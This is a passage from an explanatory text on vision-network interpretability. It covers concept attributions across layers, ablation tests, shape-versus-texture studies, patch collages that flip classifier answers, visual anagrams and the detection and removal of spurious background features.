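De Santis and colleagues calculated Visual-TCAV attributions at the last seven layers of several convolutional networks, averaging over 200 photographs per class. The attributions rose substantially with depth and were usually highest in the final layer. For the class "golf ball", however, "dimples" and "spherical" sometimes had higher attributions in earlier layers. Such exceptions depended on both the network and the concept. In a network that sorted celebrity portraits by gender, "lipstick" and "beard" already favoured one class over the other in early layers, perhaps because the task was simpler.

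The researchers attribute the general rise in attribution to late neurons being more specific to particular classes. This specificity also changes what a CAV measures. At a late layer, the photographs of stripes may activate channels for striped animals, so the "striped" CAV picks up some of the evidence for "zebra" as a whole. Its attribution can therefore rise even if the stripes themselves don't matter more.

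The baseline can also make the two layers' explanations differ. Visual-TCAV uses a baseline of zero for all activations in the chosen layer, but zero in one layer does not generally produce zero in the next. Suppose later = ReLU(early + 0.5) and the logit equals the later activation. If a photograph gives an early activation of 1, the logit is 1.5. Setting the early activation to zero lowers the logit to 0.5, so the early layer gets a total attribution of 1. Setting the later activation to zero lowers the logit to 0, so the later layer gets 1.5. Visual-TCAV rescales its totals, which hides this gap, but the baseline still affects how credit is divided among each layer's channels and how the classes are ranked. Both layers would get a total of 1 if the later layer's baseline were 0.5, the activation produced by setting the early layer to zero.

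### A procedure for finding the cause

These causes call for different tests, which a researcher can combine as follows:

1. Fix the target. Use the same quantity at both layers, such as the car logit or its lead over one named rival.
2. Fix the baseline. Choose one altered version of the photograph, such as the same scene with the wheel painted out. Run it through the network once and take the neutral values for both layers from that run.
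3. Repeat the measurement over many seeds and sets of random photographs, and include random directions as a control. If the gap between the layers is no larger than the spread between runs, there may be nothing to explain.
4. Ablate the concept in the middle layer, then measure both the related late concept and the logit.
5. If both fall, restore the late concept to its original strength while the middle one stays ablated, and measure the logit again.

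Step 4 measures both quantities because either can change without the other. Kim, Han and colleagues tested links between layers by measuring a late concept, while many other ablation experiments record only accuracy or the class score. The table gives the likely explanation for each result.

| Late concept | Logit | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | The class uses the middle concept, at least partly through the late one if step 5 restores some of the logit |
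| Falls | Stays the same | The middle concept feeds the late one, but the class does not need it for this image |
| Stays the same | Falls | The evidence takes another route, such as a skip connection or a different late concept |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The middle concept is present but unused, or another concept can replace it |

Step 5 separates the wheel's effect through the car concept from its direct effect on the logit. Suppose the car network also has a skip connection from the wheel, so that logit = 2 × car + 0.5 × wheel. With wheel and window at 1, the logit is 2.5. Ablating the wheel lowers both the car unit and the logit to 0. Restoring the car unit to 1 with the wheel still ablated raises the logit to 2, so 2 units of the wheel's effect passed through the car concept and 0.5 reached the logit directly.

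The last row of the table needs a further test, because ablating a concept on its own has no effect either when the network doesn't use it or when another concept can substitute for it. In the network where either part is enough, ablating the wheel alone changes nothing, but ablating the wheel and the window together lowers the logit from 2 to 0. Ablating related concepts as a group can reveal such substitutes.

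Ablating a concept also removes whatever else lies along its direction. If the "red" CAV partly points towards "triangle", ablating red also removes some of the evidence for triangles. Ablating an unrelated concept of equal strength from the same layer shows how much damage any ablation does, but it does not correct for this overlap. Editing the photograph, for example by changing a triangle from red to blue, is a check that does not depend on the CAV.

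## Whether arrangement and background matter to the decision

InceptionV1's car neuron has weights that make it respond more strongly when windows are above wheels. But a network with such a neuron may not depend on it, because wheels and windows anywhere in a photograph may be enough to produce the label "car". The road under the car may also affect the decision. Researchers have tested both possibilities by shuffling pieces of photographs, swapping textures, pasting in other objects and removing background concepts from the network.

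### Adding up evidence from small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a network that cannot use the arrangement of distant parts. Their BagNet is a ResNet-50 in which 1 × 1 filters replace many of the 3 × 3 ones, so the receptive fields in the last convolutional layer are only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The network scores every patch of that size for every class, then averages the scores:

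logit = (evidence in patch 1 + evidence in patch 2 + …) ÷ number of patches

A classifier using 33-pixel patches ranked the right class in its top five for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs, compared with about 93% for an ordinary ResNet-50. With 17-pixel patches, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's. Most ImageNet photographs therefore contain enough small clues to place the right class in the top five.

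Such a network can score loose parts higher than the whole object. Suppose each wheel adds 2 to the sum for "bicycle", and the frame and saddle add 1 each. A bicycle then gets 6, while five loose wheels get 10. BagNets often identified the tench by fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera. A BagNet also classified a photograph labelled "cleaver" as "Granny Smith" because the edges of cucumber slices looked like apples. VGG-16 misclassified that photograph too.

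Brendel and Bethge masked well-separated patches, one at a time and then all together, to test whether ordinary networks also add up separate clues. If they do, the joint drop in the logit equals the sum of the separate drops. The car network that needs both parts fails this test, because removing both lowers the logit no further than removing one. VGG-16 came close to passing for patches more than 30 pixels apart, while deeper networks showed more interaction between patches. The test cannot establish exact addition, because it measured a correlation across images. That correlation would be perfect even if the joint drop were always twice the sum.

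### Texture against shape

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks classify images by shape or texture when the two conflict. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the texture of another, to make 1,280 images such as a cat with elephant skin. People and networks sorted them into 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

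The researchers then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose the shape 81% of the time. The preference for texture therefore depended heavily on the training images and was not fixed by the architecture.

Later work found several faults in the test. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the texture often included colour and pieces of outline. The texture also covered the background, which gives a network that adds up patches more evidence for the texture's class. Human participants answered by clicking icons that showed silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

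Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that the percentages are ratios, so a network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same percentages as one that recognises 80% and 20%. When convolutional networks could choose from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, they named the shape in 4% of the images, the texture in 21%, and neither in about three-quarters.

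Their replacement test shows shape and texture in separate images and measures sensitivity to each:

sensitivity = average of (1 ÷ rank of the right class)

If the right class ranks first for one image and fourth for another, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.25) ÷ 2 = 0.625. For a ResNet-50 with basic training, texture accounted for 0.49 of the combined sensitivity to shape and texture, compared with 0.77 on the older images. More accurate versions of ResNet-50 tended to be more sensitive to both. OpenCLIP and DINOv2 were more sensitive to shape than to texture. The shapes come from categories such as clocks and the textures from others such as strawberries, so the exact balance depends on the choice of categories.

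### A whale and a baseball

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes a collage that exploits the way GoogLeNet adds up evidence. When the researchers compared the activations that support "grey whale" and "great white shark", they noticed a detector that responded both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. They pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's top class became "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it became "baseball".

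An invented example shows why size matters. The sea and the grey body already give the shark class a high score, so the small ball needs to add only a little more.

| | Grey whale | Great white shark | Baseball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whale photograph | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Added by a small ball | 0 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Total with the small ball | 6 | 6.5 | 4 |
| Total with a ball three times the area | 6 | 9.5 | 12 |

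GoogLeNet averages over positions before its final sum, so evidence for teeth counts equally wherever it occurs, and the ball does not have to be near the whale's mouth. Earlier layers can still respond to the arrangement of parts, but in this case they did not stop the ball's stitching from counting as teeth.

The researchers tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 training images of the original class, and changed the classifier's answer to the intended class in about 40% of images. This rose to about half when they chose the best patch size and corner for each image. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* presents these as hand-picked cases, and some worked less well. For example, adding noodles to a frying pan was less effective at changing the answer to "wok".

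Herdt and Otero Baguer automated the idea. For each ImageNet class, they stacked crops for six concepts into one image, as in their Malamute test, but took the crops only from photographs that an ordinary ResNet-50 had assigned to other classes. For "basketball", two crops came from photographs classified as a volleyball, and the other four from photographs classified as a balloon, a racket, a wooden spoon and a rugby ball, yet the network classified the stack as a basketball.

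This worked for 71% of classes with concepts from the last convolutional layer and for 30% with concepts from a middle layer. In the attack-resistant ResNet-50, the figures were 43% and 14%. The stacks have no sensible overall layout, so the network does not need one to recognize these classes. But the last-layer crops were 74 pixels wide, enough to hold a whole ball or face with its parts in order. The researchers also excluded photographs based on the network's answer rather than what the photographs showed, so some crops may have shown the target object.

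### Suppressing shape, texture and colour separately

A network may follow texture when it conflicts with other clues, yet still classify images accurately without it. Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one kind of clue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 photographs in 16 categories and tested 20 people on the same images. They disrupted shape by cutting each photograph into a grid and shuffling the pieces. They suppressed texture by smoothing fine detail while keeping strong edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to grey.

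The table shows accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original photographs.

| | 9 pieces shuffled | 36 pieces shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
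| CLIP's ViT | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The column for nine pieces is the most direct test of arrangement, because each piece is about 75 pixels wide, enough for a wheel or a face. Shuffling these pieces reduced accuracy only slightly for people and current networks. Shuffling 36 smaller pieces breaks up the parts as well as their arrangement. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, not texture.

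The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture, so the improvement from 27.6% to 61.8% comes from training. Some of it may come from training on similar images, because modern training often alters or blanks out parts of photographs. We can infer little about a class such as Granny Smith from the small effect of removing colour, since none of the 16 categories is a fruit.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, object that a larger drop in accuracy may only mean that one alteration destroyed more information than another. They estimate the damage from simple hand-designed image features:

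damage = 1 − (separation of categories in the altered images ÷ separation in the originals)

Separation is the spread between the categories' averages divided by the spread within categories. Damage is the fraction of separation lost, so a fall from 2 to 1.5 is a damage of 0.25. At equal damage, blurring the texture reduced the accuracy of all five convolutional networks more than distorting the shape did, which reverses the earlier conclusion.

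However, Jiang and colleagues also changed the alterations. They bent the images instead of shuffling pieces, and they used a Gaussian blur, which Burgert and colleagues had found to preserve shape less well than their main smoothing method. Even at one fixed setting, without matching the damage, the blur hurt four of the five networks more than the bending did. The reversal is therefore partly due to the choice of alterations, and neither study establishes a general ranking of shape and texture.

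The transformers' advantage is clearer. At those fixed settings, five vision transformers kept an average of 84% of their accuracy under either blur or distortion, while the convolutional networks kept 68% under blur and 72% under distortion. Architecture may not be the cause, since in Burgert and colleagues' table a ResNet-50 with modern training does about as well as the ViT on shuffled pieces.

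### The same pieces in a different order

None of these tests makes arrangement the only clue. An earlier test, described in *MindSet* (2024), came closer by using silhouettes whose parts were put together wrongly. People did much worse on these than on whole silhouettes, while networks did about equally well on both.

In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make sets of 16 square pieces that form one object, such as a wolf, and can be reordered to form another, such as an elephant. A network that only adds up evidence from the pieces cannot tell the two apart. A pair counts as correct only if the network recognises both objects, so with nine categories, guessing succeeds about 1.2% of the time.

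| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet | Anagram pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 61.3% | 5.5% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labels | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained on images with text | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| DINOv2-B/14, trained on images alone | 84.1% | 61.1% |

ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. The two ViT-B/16 networks have almost the same ImageNet accuracy but very different anagram scores, so a network's ability to use arrangement cannot be judged from its accuracy. Training on repainted images had greatly increased the preference for shape, but it had little or no effect on the anagram score.

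In DINOv2, this ability depends on the middle layers. The anagram score fell sharply when the researchers allowed patches in a middle layer to attend only to others one or two steps away. Blocking attention to those close neighbours made little difference. Early and late layers depended less on distant patches.

The anagrams look like paintings, so some networks may have failed because the style was unfamiliar. Testing the same networks on generated paintings that do not share pieces would show how much this matters. Style probably does not explain everything, though. Doshi and colleagues also compared activations inside the networks and found that, throughout ResNet-50, two images made from the same pieces produced more similar activations than two images of the same object. In EVA-CLIP, another network trained with text, this was also true in the early layers, but in the late layers two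 images of the same object produced the more similar activations.

These results fit with the shuffling tests. A photograph of a dog usually contains enough recognisable parts for both people and networks to identify it even when the parts are out of order. In an anagram, the parts alone don't identify the object. Many current networks trained with text or without labels can use the arrangement, while BagNets cannot and a standard ResNet-50 seldom does. The networks with higher anagram scores also tended to rely more on the object than on its background, with a correlation of 0.76 across models. Better training could explain both the higher scores and the greater reliance on the object.

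### Graffiti on a freight car

Classifiers can use the background and other things that appear with an object as clues to its class, just as they use its parts. The freight car circuit in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* includes graffiti as well as a container and wheels. Graffiti appears on many freight cars in ImageNet but is not a defining feature of them.

The researchers examined seven ImageNet classes for which earlier work had reported spurious features. For each class, they traced the circuit of a single photograph, picked out the spurious feature by eye and ablated it. They then tested whether the network could distinguish photographs of the class from photographs that showed only the spurious feature. They measured this with AUC. For freight cars, whose spurious feature is graffiti, AUC is the probability that a random photograph of a freight car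 gets a higher freight car score than a random photograph of graffiti without a freight car.

| | Accuracy on ImageNet | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.849 | 0.854 |
| Spurious feature ablated | 0.848 | 0.904 |
| SpuFix | 0.848 | 0.917 |

SpuFix, an existing method, analyses all the training images of a class. Ablating a feature found in one photograph achieved about four-fifths of SpuFix's improvement, so such features evidently matter in many other photographs.

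The nearly unchanged accuracy is weaker evidence that the ablation did no harm. ImageNet has 50 validation photographs per class, so misclassifying every freight car would lower overall accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. Accuracy on the seven classes would be a better check. The researchers also knew which spurious features to look for, so the test does not show how reliably people would spot unknown ones.

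### Searching without a list

Chen and colleagues search for spurious features automatically, using the global weights and co-activation counts from their transcoders. For a chosen class, they find the concept that most influences its logit, then compare how strongly each earlier concept is linked to that concept with how often the two are active together. They take the counts from images of the class in three collections, so that the results don't depend on the peculiarities of one.

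A concept counts as causal if it is strongly linked to the class and often active in the class's images. If it is often active but weakly linked, it is not distinctive, since many classes may share it. If it is strongly linked but seldom active, it counts as spurious. In a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, the search found graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", both of which earlier research had also identified.

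The rule would miss a spurious clue that appears in nearly every photograph, such as the rails under freight cars, and could flag a genuine part that is often out of view. A strong weight between concepts that are seldom active together can also be an artefact of overlapping vectors. Candidates from the search therefore need testing, and the two published examples are too few to estimate how many would pass.

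### Waterbirds on land

Chen and colleagues tested removing background features on Waterbirds, an image dataset in which waterbirds usually appear over water and landbirds over land. They trained a linear classifier on the final activations of CLIP ViT-B/32 to tell the two kinds of bird apart. It did badly on waterbirds over land, where its accuracy was lowest.

To find the background features, they traced one set of circuits for training images with water and another for those with land. They assumed that features in both sets identified the birds and that features in only one set reflected the background. They then replaced the activations of these presumed background features with their averages.

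| Method | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| Random active concepts removed | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| BatchTopK sparse autoencoder | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| SpLiCE | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Transcoder circuits | 0.95 | 0.71 |

The transcoder circuits improved worst-group accuracy by 23 percentage points, nearly twice the gain from SpLiCE, an earlier method in which a person removes concepts such as "bamboo" and "forest" from the last layer. The sparse autoencoders had the same dictionary size and sparsity as the transcoder, and the researchers used them in the same way, so the comparison between the two suggests that the transcoder's features are better.

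However, both reported groups have land backgrounds. If an ablation merely made the classifier choose "waterbird" more often, it would also raise accuracy on waterbirds over land and lower it on landbirds over land. The random ablation seems to have caused the opposite shift, which shows that removing features can make the classifier favour one answer. Testing landbirds over water would distinguish the two explanations, because accuracy on them should rise if the classifier now ignores the background and fall if it simply favours "waterbird".

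The rule for choosing features could also remove some that describe birds. If most of the training images with water show waterbirds, a feature for webbed feet might appear only in the water circuits, and the method would treat it as background.

### When background is legitimate evidence

Whether relying on a background clue is an error depends partly on what the label means. In GoogLeNet's mixed4c layer, the same water activations support "seashore", "starfish" and "sea lion". Water is part of a seashore but only context for a starfish. Texture can also define a class. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on satellite images relied heavily on texture, as one would expect for classes such as fields and residential areas.

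Context can also be sound evidence, as long as it remains reliable where people use the network. Suppose a blurred bird could equally well be a waterbird or a landbird, but 90% of birds photographed over water are waterbirds. Choosing "waterbird" for a bird over water will be right nine times out of ten, while guessing without considering the water will be right only half the time. In a collection where half the birds over water are landbirds, the water doesn't help, and a network that still relies on it will make avoidable mistakes. Removing a clue also causes errors where the clue works, which may be why accuracy on landbirds over land fell from 0.98 to 0.95.

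A bird feeder attracts hummingbirds, so it is a reasonable clue when a small bird is hard to make out. But a feeder with no bird in sight is not a hummingbird, however often the two occur together. What matters here is whether the network uses the clue to support evidence of the object or as a substitute for it. Two invented freight car networks show the difference:

first logit = 3 × train parts + 2 × graffiti

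second logit = 3 × train parts + 2 × (the smaller of train parts and graffiti)

Both networks give a logit of 5 for a freight car with graffiti, where both concepts have an activation of 1. Ablating the graffiti lowers both logits to 3, so this ablation does not distinguish the networks. For graffiti on a wall with no train, the first network gives a logit of 2 and the second gives 0. The first can misclassify the wall as a freight car if every other class scores below 2, as GoogLeNet misclassified a whale with a baseball as a shark. To detect this kind of error, researchers need photographs that contain the clue without the object, like those in the AUC test.
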